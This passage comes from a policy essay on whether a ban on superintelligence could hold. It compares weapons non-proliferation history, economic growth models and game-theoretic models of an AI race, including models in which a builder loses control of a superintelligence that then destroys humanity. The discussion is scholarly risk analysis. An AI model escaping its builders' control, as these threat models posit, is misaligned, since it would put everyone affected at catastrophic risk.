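Supporters of a ban on superintelligence also point to how governments have enforced non-proliferation. On the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares cite the American strike on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent. Before the strike, the International Atomic Energy Agency calculated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, not far from the 90 percent needed for a bomb. Inspectors have had no access to key sites since, and what happened to the uranium is uncertain, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. A second war began in February 2026. Iran is still a party to the NPT, but its politicians are debating whether to leave, as Fakti.bg's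 *Iran Has Not Decided to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* reports. The precedent is hardly encouraging, because the attacks damaged Iran's nuclear sites but also made it harder to know what Iran is doing.

### Biological weapons

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, a decision that Bill Joy later took as his model. The United States had been developing these weapons since the Second World War, and its trials in the Pacific suggested that germs released from aircraft could infect people over a very large area. Giving up weapons that probably worked was an act of restraint, but the United States had a substitute in nuclear weapons, which Nixon's advisers believed already deterred an attack. They also believed that germs were slow and unpredictable in battle, and that American research could show poorer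 countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972. It prohibits countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but its members created no body to carry out inspections. The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three official custodians. Soon after signing, it set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes, and expanded a secret weapons programme that came to employ tens of thousands of people to work on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

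The objector's best evidence about treaties is probably that the Soviet Union, one of the convention's sponsors, broke it on a huge scale for well over a decade, even though its main rival, the United States, had stopped. Some Soviet officials apparently assumed that the Americans were cheating too, and no inspector could show them otherwise.

Supporters of a ban can reply that a treaty without inspections is a poor guide to one that has them. They can add that the United States did not restart its programme when it learned of the Soviet one, and that almost every country has now joined the convention. These points are fair, but inspections have limits too. United Nations inspectors began work in Iraq in 1991, but Iraq did not admit to making biological weapons until 1995. A secret AI project might be easier to find because large data centres use so much electricity, but if it needed to succeed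 only once, it would have to stay hidden for much less time.

### Exotic weapons

Maas lists many weapons that governments considered but did without, and he thinks the list is probably too short because unbuilt weapons leave few records. The usual objection is that these weapons were no good, which is true of several of his examples. Maas replies that people often assume this in hindsight, and that in a few cases officials did worry about risks, treaties or public opinion.

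The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union abandoned radiological weapons, sometimes called "death dust", which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. The American army tested some in Utah around 1950. The materials that give off the most radiation decay quickly, so an army cannot store them for long, and the people handling them need heavy shielding. A reactor that could produce them could also produce plutonium for bombs. In 1979 the Americans and Soviets proposed a treaty banning radiological weapons. Other countries never agreed to it, but nobody built an arsenal anyway, mostly because the weapons were of little use.

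In 1954 Edward Teller, the physicist who had helped invent the hydrogen bomb, proposed a 10-gigaton bomb, with about 670,000 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Officials turned him down. Some found the idea appalling, but the bomb would also have used its explosive power inefficiently. The area that a blast flattens grows roughly with the yield to the power of two thirds, so 10,000 one-megaton bombs would flatten about 22 times as much ground as Teller's single bomb, and aircraft could carry them. The rule becomes unreliable for so large an explosion, but armed forces had little reason to want one. They have since moved towards smaller and more accurate warheads.

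Weather modification was slightly more useful. From 1967 to 1972 American aircraft seeded clouds over Laos and Vietnam to lengthen the rainy season and turn North Vietnamese supply routes to mud. Nobody could be sure how much extra rain fell. The flights stopped five years before countries signed the convention against hostile weather modification in 1977. Press reports and angry senators did more to end them than treaties, which Maas credits with ending such programmes. The treaty may have helped prevent a revival, but governments were giving up a weak weapon.

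The American nuclear ramjet is a more awkward case for both sides. It would have powered a cruise missile that could fly for days at low altitude. Engineers ran a full-size engine on the ground in 1964, but the Pentagon cancelled the project that year. Ballistic missiles were faster and already worked, while the ramjet would have scattered radiation over any country it crossed, including allies. The weapon seemed abandoned for half a century, until Putin announced in 2018 that Russia was developing a nuclear-powered cruise missile. In October 2025 Russia said it had flown one for 14,000 kilometres. American missile defences had given Russia a new reason to want a weapon that could approach from any direction. Countries that forgo a weapon because it is of little use may reconsider if it becomes more useful.

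American missile defence has a similar history. Project Excalibur was supposed to destroy missiles with X-ray lasers powered by a nuclear explosion, but its researchers never showed that it would work. Brilliant Pebbles, which would have put thousands of small interceptors into orbit, was more practical, but the Clinton administration cancelled it in 1993. The Cold War was over, the system was expensive, and a 1972 treaty prohibited space-based missile defences. The cancellation is probably the clearest example of treaty restraint on Maas's list. But the United States left the treaty in 2002, and in 2025 Trump ordered the development of interceptors in space.

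Maas does not think these cases make restraint in AI likely. He notes that countries found it easier to give up weapons that needed many years of work before they were useful, had no profitable uses along the way, and belonged to a single institution. AI companies can sell each improved model, and several are competing.

### Few holders and no holders

Nuclear non-proliferation has kept the number of nuclear states small, but a ban on superintelligence has to keep the number of superintelligences at zero. The NPT accepted five nuclear states from the start, and nine states now have the bomb. Yudkowsky and Soares say that humanity has done "a pretty good job" with nuclear weapons, since there has been no large nuclear war. But they also believe that one superintelligence would kill everyone, so by that standard a ban that worked only as well as the NPT would have failed.

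Suppose *n* countries could each build superintelligence, and each has the same independent probability *q* of never doing so. The probability that none does is *qⁿ*. In Bleek's data, 21 of the 31 countries that considered nuclear weapons ended up without them. If *q* were equal to that share, about 68 percent, the probability that none of 31 countries would build superintelligence would be about 1 in 175,000. If *q* were 95 percent, that probability would still be only about 20 percent. For an even chance that none of the 31 builds it, *q* would have to be nearly 98 percent.

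The odds are much better if few countries are capable. With three countries and *q* at 95 percent, the probability that none builds it is about 86 percent. These figures are only illustrative and, like the Poisson model of invention, ignore how a treaty makes countries' decisions depend on one another. But they show why a record of mostly successful restraint is not enough when one failure ends the ban.

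Some treaties do aim to eliminate a whole class of weapons. The nine nuclear states have all stayed out of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, whose first review conference was scheduled for 30 November 2026. *In Seoul, a Search for Security Beyond Nuclear Deterrence* (Asagiri, 2026) describes the dilemma of Japan and South Korea, which want to reduce nuclear dangers while relying on American weapons for protection. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is a better precedent, because it has inspectors and nearly every country has joined. By 2023 its members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared, including large American and Russian ones. But Syria used chemical weapons after joining in 2013, and Britain accused Russia of using a nerve agent in Salisbury in 2018.

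Even so, countries may accept a ban that applies to everyone more readily than one that lets a few keep what they have. Much of the disagreement at NPT conferences is about the nuclear states' failure to disarm. If superintelligence were banned before any country had built it, none would be allowed to keep it, though the strongest states would have to accept the ban too.

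## Whether the value of superintelligence makes it uniquely hard to forgo

Someone who believes superintelligence is inevitable can accept all these cases of restraint and still deny that they are much of a guide to superintelligence. Germany could close its reactors because it had coal to burn, and Sweden gave up the idea of a nuclear bomb partly because it expected American help. Barnett and colleagues think people can hold back technologies that have substitutes but not those that don't. They think AI has no substitute because it could in principle perform any task, and so raise productivity in almost every kind of work.

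Few technologies have met this standard, so the rule is hard to test. Nuclear weapons are the usual example, and most of the countries that considered building them did not, though many relied on an ally's instead. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) acknowledge in *Explosive growth from AI automation* that hardly any past technology could have raised output tenfold. The nearest comparisons they find are early farming and the machines of the Industrial Revolution, and no group of governments agreed to give up either. The claim that nobody could forgo superintelligence therefore depends less on history than on estimates of how much it would be worth, to whom, and how soon.

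### Workers that a company can copy

Economic growth is limited partly because a country can't increase its number of workers as quickly as a company can buy machines. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that software able to do a person's job would remove this limit. Investors could add labor by buying more chips, then spend the proceeds on still more chips.

Erdil and Besiroglu's simplest model has no technological progress. Output is *Y = A × L^0.7 × K^0.3*, where *L* is the number of workers, human or digital, *K* is the stock of buildings and machines, and *A* is a fixed level of productivity. People save a share *s* of output and spend it on digital workers and other capital. They calculate that if a digital worker costs no more than *$150,000 × s^(10/7)*, the economy will grow by more than 30 percent a year, which they call explosive growth. At 30 percent a year, an economy doubles in under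 three years, compared with about 23 years at 3 percent.

The estimated cost is about $15,000 per worker at 2023 chip prices, assuming programmers could make software as efficient as the human brain, which may perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. People would then have to save about 20 percent of their income, a rate many Western countries have reached in the past.

The result depends heavily on how much computation the brain is assumed to perform. At 10¹⁶ operations a second, which some estimates allow, a digital worker would cost $150,000 and people would have to save everything they produced. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that explosive growth looks unlikely at that price. But the cost of computing was halving about every 2.5 years, and at that rate a tenfold fall would take a little over eight years. Erdil and Besiroglu left out the cost of robot bodies and the rise in chip prices if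 everyone wanted chips at once. They estimated that all the computing hardware in the world at the time could have run at most 100 million digital workers.

In a second model, digital workers also do research. Ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, but growth still accelerates if *β + λ/φ > 1*, where *λ* measures how much extra research spending speeds up progress, *φ* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and *β* measures how output responds to more machines and digital workers. Estimates from American data put *λ/φ* at about 0.32, so *β* has to exceed about 0.68, which means that doubling the machines and digital workers would have to raise output by at least 60 percent. Economists often assume that output would double.

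Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine objections and judge each unlikely, or very unlikely, to prevent explosive growth. Land and energy could eventually run short, but Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that energy use could grow about a thousandfold before it matched the sunlight reaching the Earth. Robots might learn physical work much more slowly than software learns office work, which would spread the gains over decades. Essential jobs that machines could not do would also hold back the rest of the economy. They think that if someone builds AI that can do most or all jobs, explosive growth this century is about as likely as not.

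Regulation is the objection most relevant to a ban. Erdil and Besiroglu expected AI regulation to resemble nuclear arms control more than the regulation of nuclear power, with imperfect coordination and some proliferation. But they did not rule out regulation that would hold back growth for decades, especially if visible AI failures frightened people into acting. Two years later, they joined Barnett in writing that full automation was inevitable. Their growth model does not support so strong a conclusion, because it describes what would happen if people built and used the technology freely.

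Epoch AI, the research group where both men then worked, has since built a more detailed model, *GATE* (2025). It adds energy limits, the time companies need to build chip factories and data centres, and investors' uncertainty about how much computing power automation requires. It leaves out shortages of training data and assumes a fixed list of tasks to automate, although new kinds of work might appear.

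*GATE* also assumes that a benevolent planner decides how much to invest on everyone's behalf. This is a reasonable way to estimate how much society could gain, but not how much of that gain a single company or government would keep. If several companies sold equally good digital workers, competition would pass most of the benefit to their customers. Superintelligence could therefore be worth trillions to humanity but much less to the people deciding whether to break the law to build it.

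### Profits before superintelligence

AI companies already sell systems much weaker than superintelligence, and investors are paying for better ones. In 2023 AI Impacts put yearly funding for AI at around $100 billion. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) cites a forecast of $200 billion a year in private investment and an estimate that AI could be worth as much as $25.6 trillion a year worldwide. The forecast and the estimate both date from 2023, so they give only a rough idea of the sums now at stake.

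According to Matthijs Maas, governments found it easier to give up exotic weapons partly because the weapons had no commercial market. The United States, for example, had no customers to upset when it cancelled the nuclear ramjet. AI companies, however, sell models on the way to superintelligence, and can use the revenue from each one to develop the next. The industry also gains employees, shareholders and customers with each model, and many of them will oppose a ban.

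But these sales come from products that a narrow ban on superintelligence would leave legal. A firm with a large income from permitted AI would risk that income, and prison for its managers, if it started a forbidden project. The ramjet's engineers had no comparable business to protect. Profits from these products make a ban harder to pass, but they could also make established companies more careful about breaking one.

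### Decisive strategic advantage

Governments may be tempted most by the military value of superintelligence. It could give a country a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. The American monopoly on atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 fell short of this, since it did not stop the Soviet Union from building its own. Today a country would probably need to be able to disable its rivals' nuclear forces, or defend itself against them, to gain such a lead.

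In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argue that superintelligence might allow this by producing new "superweapons". They compare a country that alone had superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. The Spanish also had tens of thousands of local allies and were helped by smallpox, so the comparison may exaggerate how much their technology achieved.

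In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at the American policy research institute RAND, doubts that anyone will reach a sudden, overwhelming lead. He expects superintelligence to emerge from "a thousand incremental steps", and in some fields well before others. Even a very intelligent machine might struggle to predict the results of a military strategy, because so many causes interact. Scientists would still have to test its discoveries, and manufacturers would need time to turn them into equipment. The slow adoption of radio fits this view, unless a superintelligence could speed up its own adoption. Mazarr expects earlier AI systems to help hackers attack critical infrastructure, but he thinks no such attack would let one country dominate the rest.

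Other sceptics object to the idea of a race. Two critics writing for Lawfare, a law and security publication, argue that competition in AI has no finish line. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, thinks a country that is slower to develop advanced AI could pull ahead later if its society coped better with the technology. If these writers are right, the first country to build superintelligence would gain a valuable advantage, but not necessarily a permanent one.

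RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) helps compare the two views by modeling a leader and a follower that differ in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and how much computing hardware they have. In some simulations, the follower copies the leader's technology, the leader has trouble expanding, and the gap closes. In others, wide use of AI gives the leader experience that improves its systems and income that pays for more hardware, so even a small early lead grows into extreme dominance. A summary of the study uses the Chinese company DeepSeek to illustrate how efficient models can let a follower match the leader's capability while still trailing in AI use and infrastructure.

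The simulations do not show which outcome is more likely in practice, but they show that a leader could become dominant without AI that improves itself, and so perhaps without superintelligence. If a ban covered only superintelligence, governments would still compete for that kind of lead. They would need superintelligence less to get ahead, but a country falling behind might see it as the only way to catch up.

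### Comparison with other technologies

The table compares superintelligence with four technologies that people have held back or tried to control. The entries for superintelligence are forecasts for the case where its builder can control it.

| Technology | Size and speed of the gain | Substitutes | Who captures the gain | Profitable steps on the way | Ease of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
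| Superintelligence | Possibly enormous, perhaps within years | Weaker AI for many uses, perhaps nothing for others | Its builder, then customers and imitators | Many, since each better model can earn money | Large data centres are visible, but their work is not |
| Nuclear weapons | Very large military gain from a few bombs | An ally's weapons, or partly conventional forces | The state that owns them | Few, mainly civilian reactors and fuel | Tests are obvious, secret enrichment less so |
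| Nuclear power | Moderate, after years of construction | Coal, gas, wind and solar | Plant owners and customers, plus everyone who breathes cleaner air | Each plant sells electricity | Very easy |
| Geoengineering | Trillions of dollars a year for the world by mid-century, with cooling in a few years | Lower emissions, but these work more slowly | Almost every country, whether or not it pays | Almost none | Easy at full scale |
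| Human cloning | Personal gain in months, national advantage in decades | Ordinary reproduction and embryo testing | Mainly the parents | Animal cloning and stem-cell research | Hard, since a clone looks like any other baby |

Nuclear weapons are the closest match to superintelligence, because a state keeps most of the advantage they bring and no ordinary weapon can replace them. But civilian work offered only a few profitable steps towards the bomb, while AI developers have many profitable steps towards superintelligence.

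Geoengineering suggests that enormous value alone isn't enough to get a technology built, because a country that paid for it would share the benefits with its rivals. Governments would also be less tempted to build superintelligence if they expected its benefits to spread quickly to rivals.

Prohibited AI training may be hard to detect. AI Impacts observes that neighbours and regulators can recognize a nuclear power plant soon after construction starts, while a data centre training an AI may look much like one updating a search engine. Inspectors could find most large data centres from their electricity use, but they would need access to the chips or the software to learn what the chips were computing.

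Five technologies are too few to show which of the five characteristics matters most. The comparison does show that superintelligence would probably be harder to forgo than cloning or nuclear power, but not that it would be impossible to forgo, because no technology in the table has faced a worldwide ban backed by inspectors and the threat of force.

### What the last step adds

The temptation to break a ban depends on how much value superintelligence would add beyond what legal AI could provide. Most discussions of superintelligence's economic value include gains that people could have without it.

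In Erdil and Besiroglu's growth model, digital workers are only as productive as an average American, and explosive growth comes from having a great many of them. Read literally, a ban on systems that greatly exceed people in virtually all domains would allow such human-level workers. A country could then get most of the model's growth without building superintelligence, so the model only weakly supports the claim that such a ban would fail.

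Many supporters of a ban would not accept this arrangement. Millions of human-level AI researchers working day and night might soon discover how to build superintelligence, and a large enough group of them might itself amount to a superintelligence. Either would reduce *N*, the smallest effort that could produce superintelligence, perhaps very quickly. A ban that also covered human-level systems would keep *N* higher, but people would have to give up much more to comply. Supporters therefore have to choose between a narrower ban that requires people to give up little but may be easy to evade, and a broader one that is safer but more tempting to break.

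*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) gives the best estimate of how much economic growth the broader ban would prevent. Sytsma, an economist at RAND, compared a "Tool World", where AI only assists people, with an "Agent World", where it can replace them completely. Annual growth was on average 3.8 percentage points higher in the Agent World. The median difference was 2.6 points, so a few very fast simulations raised the average. When AI agents made up at least 90 percent of the research workforce, annual growth was at least 25 points higher in the Agent World by 2045.

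Sytsma estimated that staying in the Tool World until 2045 would be justified only if it brought other benefits, such as safety or stability, worth 1.2 to 2.8 times a year's GDP. A government might well accept that loss to avoid a disaster. The growth figures are also an upper bound, because RAND assumes safe AI that does what its owners want, which nobody has yet shown how to build. Since the Agent World includes both human-level AI and superintelligence, giving up superintelligence alone should cost less.

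Barnett and colleagues give a reason to expect a large gap between tools and full automation. A cleaner with a better vacuum still has to be in the room, but a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms without anyone present. The same limit applies to any process in which machines do most of the work but have to wait for a person to do the rest.

Erdil and Besiroglu express this as a formula. If people still do a share *f* of tasks and machines can do almost unlimited amounts of everything else, output rises by a factor of *f^((1−ρ)/ρ)*. The number *ρ* is negative when tasks depend on one another, and more negative the more strongly they do. If *ρ* is −1, the factor is *1/f²*, so automating the last few tasks adds far more to output than automating the first few. Automating half of all tasks would multiply output by 4, automating 90 percent by 100, and automating 95 percent by 400.

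This is a good argument that people will want to finish automating human work, but it applies less well to going beyond human ability. Once human-level machines can do every task, a superintelligence has no human delays left to remove. Its extra value would have to come from doing existing jobs better or from doing things that no number of human-level workers could do, such as curing a disease they had all failed to cure. Erdil and Besiroglu list the economic value of superhuman intelligence among their open questions. They offer a rough intuition, which they admit may be naive, that a brain twice as large might be four times as valuable.

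Even if the last step had only modest economic value, its military value could be decisive. Two countries with equally good human-level AI might each think that a slightly more capable system would break the deadlock. Militaries will usually pay more than businesses for the same improvement if it would win a war.

### From high value to impossibility

A ban could still hold even if superintelligence were very valuable, because someone who broke the ban might not be able to profit much from it. To get the growth in Erdil and Besiroglu's first model, a country would have to spend around a fifth of its income on chips and other capital every year, which inspectors would notice. A secret laboratory also could not advertise its digital workers to foreign companies. Unless the violator became powerful enough to ignore everyone else, it would have to use its superintelligence quietly and give up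 most of the income. Anyone running a hidden project is therefore more likely to want military power than profit.

A country's reason to race also depends on how much better it is to come first than second. Abraham and colleagues model two countries that can develop AGI at a normal pace or hurry and take less care. The country that gets there first receives *A*, and the other receives *B*. If, for example, hurrying raises a country's chance of being first from 50 to 80 percent, its expected gain from hurrying is 0.3 × (*A* − *B*). It will hurry if this gain is greater than the harm it expects from the extra danger. If the technology spreads quickly, *B* will be close to *A*, and the country will have little reason to hurry even if both amounts are enormous.

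Abraham and colleagues conclude that both countries can get stuck in a race neither wants, but that cooperation becomes more stable when they think the dangers outweigh the advantage of being first. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise found that dangers that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation. These are useful models of a race, but they are poor evidence that a ban is impossible. Abraham and colleagues assume that one of the two countries will develop AGI, so neither government in their model can choose a future in which nobody does.

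The value of superintelligence also affects how hard countries will work to stop another from violating a ban. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect a state to sabotage any rival project that seems close to producing an overwhelming advantage. It might secretly corrupt a training run or, if that failed, attack the data centres. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think the threat could deter states from trying to dominate each other. MAIM differs from a permanent ban, since all three also want the United States to stay competitive in AI. But it relies on the same motive as the inevitability argument. If superintelligence is extremely valuable to the country that has it, preventing a rival from getting it may be almost as valuable.

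Suppose a government would gain *G* if a secret project succeeded and lose *L* if others discovered and destroyed it. If *p* is the chance of success, the project is worth trying only when *pG* is greater than *(1 − p)L*. With a 10 percent chance of success, a penalty *L* of one ninth of the gain is just enough to deter it. If the gain were ten times larger, the same penalty would still be enough as long as better inspection reduced the chance of success to about 1 percent. Enforcers would have reason to spend much more on inspection, because they would also have more to lose.

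Deterrence works best for military value, which one country gains at another's expense. It works less well for economic value, because a country that used superintelligence to cure cancer might make its neighbours better off. They would then be less willing to risk a war to stop it, at least until its wealth began to look threatening. Deterrence might also fail against a ruler who expected to be overthrown anyway and so had little to lose.

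Mazarr thinks the threat behind MAIM is not credible. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites on the other's territory without using nuclear weapons, and that neither would know when to attack. A country that reached superintelligence first might also be able to prevent the attack. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* adds that governments could miss a real advance or mistake ordinary work for a dangerous project. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned its lead in AI into a permanent advantage.

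On Mazarr's gradual path, no single step would win everything, so countries would be less tempted to break a ban. The ban would also be harder to enforce, because few would see any one step as serious enough to justify an attack. A treaty could reduce this problem by setting a limit in advance, such as a maximum size for training runs, and letting inspectors check it. Inspectors could then report a violation without having to guess how close a country was to superintelligence.

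Governments' beliefs about the value of superintelligence may matter more than its true value, which nobody knows. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which participants who thought AGI would give the first country to build it a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive American response to a rival's breakthrough. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) consider an all-out race based on that belief dangerous and would rather make the United States able to withstand a rival's advances. Governments that shared the belief might enforce a ban more vigorously, but they would also be quicker to suspect one another of breaking it and to start their own projects in case the suspicion was right.

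## How the incentive changes if the builder may lose control

Estimates of what superintelligence would be worth to a country usually assume that the country could control it. If the country lost control and everyone died, it would have gained nothing. Grace points out that people leave many possible machines unbuilt because nobody wants them, such as a machine that spreads caviar on roads. She argues that a superintelligence that would very probably destroy its maker is another such machine, so nobody has an economic incentive to build it. Somebody might still build it by mistake.

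On the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares likewise argue that no country that understood the danger would have a reason to hurry. They point out that North Korea defied international law to build nuclear weapons but has not used them, because its leaders know that nobody would win a nuclear war.

The argument that a builder may lose control of superintelligence challenges line 2 of the inevitability objection, which holds that superintelligence is valuable to at least one actor who could build it. If the challenge succeeds, the record of technologies that people failed to resist matters much less, because people wanted those technologies. Grace compares the situation to how people everywhere eat hardly any sand. They avoid it without a treaty because they know it is bad to eat.

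The argument is strongest if disaster is nearly certain, and Grace admits that few people are that pessimistic. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that a leader might risk a 5 percent chance of killing everyone for a 95 percent chance of great power, so they still want inspections and enforcement. The people in charge might also accept worse odds than their citizens would, perhaps because they cared a lot about scientific glory and expected the disaster to come late.

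### A game with two rivals

Suppose that two countries could each build superintelligence. If neither does, each gets 0.5, the value of carrying on as before. If one builds it alone and keeps control, that country gets 1 and its rival gets 0.2. If both build, each is equally likely to finish first, so each gets 0.6 on average if the winner keeps control. The first country to build it loses control with probability *p*, and then both countries get 0. These numbers are invented to illustrate how the incentive changes as *p* rises.

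| Chance of losing control (*p*) | Neither builds | Building alone | Being left behind | Both build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.54 |
| 30% | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.42 |
| 60% | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.24 |

If both build, each expects 0.6 × (1 − *p*), which is more than 0.5 when *p* is below 1/6. In that case, both countries prefer racing over mutual restraint, and neither has a selfish reason to want a ban.

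When the chance of losing control is between 1/6 and 1/2, the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by building, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had both held back. At 30 percent, each country's payoff is 0.42 if both build and 0.5 if both hold back. A country that holds back alone gets only 0.14, so they need an agreement with inspectors and penalties.

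If the chance of losing control is above 1/2, a country that trusts its rival to hold back has no reason to build, because building alone is worth less than the 0.5 it gets from mutual restraint. Mutual restraint is therefore stable, but so is a race, because a country that expects its rival to build does better by building too. As the danger grows, a country needs less trust to hold back. When the chance of losing control is 60 percent, it should hold back if it is at least 62 percent sure that its rival will do the same. When the chance is 90 percent, it needs to be only about 9 percent sure. Grace, using different payoffs and a 50 percent chance of doom, also found that each player should copy the other.

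A payoff of 0 for losing control implies that extinction is only slightly worse than falling behind, which few people would accept. If the payoff were −4, a country that trusted its rival would hold back once *p* passed 10 percent, and the prisoner's dilemma would begin at about 2 percent. How bad leaders think a disaster would be can therefore matter as much as how likely they think it is.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar game to argue that a moratorium can be in a country's own interest. It assumes that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. Its formulas can be applied to a winner-takes-all race between two evenly matched countries, with little doubt that superintelligence is possible. They imply that both countries could keep to a pause if they thought losing control was at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory was good.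 If they thought it was about nine times as bad, each would pause even while the other raced.

Two of the paper's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2025 statement, and the paper has not been peer reviewed. A bigger limitation is that a pause doesn't prevent superintelligence in the paper's model. If both countries pause, one of them still wins eventually, but safely. The model therefore supports a conditional prohibition better than a permanent ban, under which nobody could ever win.

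### When fear does not slow a race

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) comes close to the opposite conclusion. It considers a race already under way, in which each side expects the other to deploy its system if it does not go first. A catastrophe would harm both sides equally, whoever caused it, so the harm cancels out of a country's decision to lead or follow. In the game above, a country whose rival is certain to build compares 0.6 × (1 − *p*) with 0.2 × (1 − *p*), and a worse catastrophe lowers both by the same amount.

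Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a government that does not strike first can expect to survive, so it becomes more cautious as the potential destruction grows. In his AI race, waiting offers no protection. He uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which countries deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so, and calculates that this region grows as the potential catastrophe gets worse.

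The incentive to go first grows if each side thinks it is the more careful one. Suppose a government values avoiding catastrophe at 100, and believes it has a 70 percent chance of building a safe system while its rival has 60 percent. Going first is then worth an extra 10, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". The people most frightened of superintelligence could have the strongest reason to hurry. Tan thinks the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all justified their work in roughly this way.

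Tan's result depends on the rival going ahead anyway, which is what a ban is meant to prevent. He says that Abraham and colleagues reached a more hopeful result because they modelled the choice before a race begins. A shared fear of losing control is therefore more useful for negotiating a ban early than for stopping two countries that each think the other is weeks from finishing. Tan's remedies include sharing the prize, which would narrow the gap between coming first and second.

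### Racing to the Precipice

The calculations so far also assume that *p* is the same whether there is one builder or two. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model in which the danger depends on the race. Each team has a level of skill between 0 and *µ* and chooses a level of precaution between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of skill minus precaution finishes first, and the chance of disaster is 1 minus that team's precaution. A less skilled team can therefore still win by taking less precaution.

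How far the teams cut corners depends on their number, *n*, and their enmity, *e*. At *e* = 0, a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If nobody knows how skilled anyone is, the chance of disaster is 1 − *µ*/(*en*), or zero if *µ* is at least *en*. With *µ* = 1 and full enmity, the chance is 50 percent for two teams and 80 percent for five. If the enmity is halved, two teams take full precautions and run no risk, but five teams still run a 60 percent risk.

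Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information can increase the risk. If the two bitter rivals know each other's skill, the risk rises from 50 to 67 percent, because a leader with a rival close behind takes fewer precautions. This could be a problem for a treaty that relies on inspectors, who might reveal how close each country is. But every team in the model is trying to build AI, so the model leaves out the reassurance an inspector can provide by confirming that a rival has stopped.

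If racing raises the danger, two countries can be trapped even by a fairly safe technology. Suppose a careful country working alone has a 5 percent chance of losing control, but two racing countries have a 20 percent chance. With the earlier payoffs, building alone is worth 0.95, while a race gives each country 0.48, slightly less than if neither had built. The added danger also weakens Tan's argument, because a country that joins the race makes its own destruction more likely. If joining raised the risk from 40 percent to more than 80 percent, the country would do better to let its rival build alone.

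In a 2023 Time article, Grace compared AI developers to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. One person wants to sprint because he thinks he would be more careful than his rival Bob, although sprinting may drown them all. In one of her models, the best response to a reckless rival is to put everything into safety, even if that means giving up any chance of finishing first. She assumes that a misaligned system has only a 7 percent chance of causing doom, but that half the benefit of one side's safety work reaches the other. She warns that these models are crude and that the best response depends on the numbers used.

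### The reply that builders will disagree about the risk

An objector can accept this arithmetic and still argue that the people who build superintelligence will be those who think *p* is low. Yudkowsky and Soares put it close to 1. Roussel and colleagues report that the median forecast of human extinction in expert surveys is often around 5 percent. They also report that 38 to 51 percent of more than 2,700 researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of disasters on that scale. These surveys asked about advanced AI in general, not about a hurried race to superintelligence. Still, a leader who accepted the 5 percent figure and the payoffs in the table would race.

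Leaders may also race despite knowing that the risk is higher. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if they found falling behind a rival unacceptable. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) accepts that a country confident of winning might prefer to race, but argues that nobody knows in advance who will win, and that a winner that rushed would face the same danger as everyone else.

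Roussel and colleagues think that governments are becoming more worried. They cite opinion polls, President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park the same year. But President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and signing the declaration required very little of these governments. This evidence suggests that officials have heard the warnings, but it gives less reason to think they would give up a military advantage because of them.

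Matthew Barnett, co-author of the Mechanize essay on inevitability, goes further and denies that there is a coordination problem. He argued this in a comment on Sharpe's *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* (2025), using a model from *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) by the economist Charles Jones. In the model, a single planner weighs faster growth against the risk of extinction. Barnett observes that AI's builders would die in a catastrophe too, and that everyone would share much of the benefit from higher incomes and new medicines. So he thinks each company already weighs most of what matters to society. He says that if some companies move faster than others would like, the reason is "epistemic, not game-theoretic", meaning that they estimate the risks and benefits differently.

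Jones's results show how much a small disagreement about the risk can matter. Under one set of assumptions, the planner should use the AI for 40 years if it carries a 1 percent annual risk of extinction, but stop at once if the risk is 2 percent.

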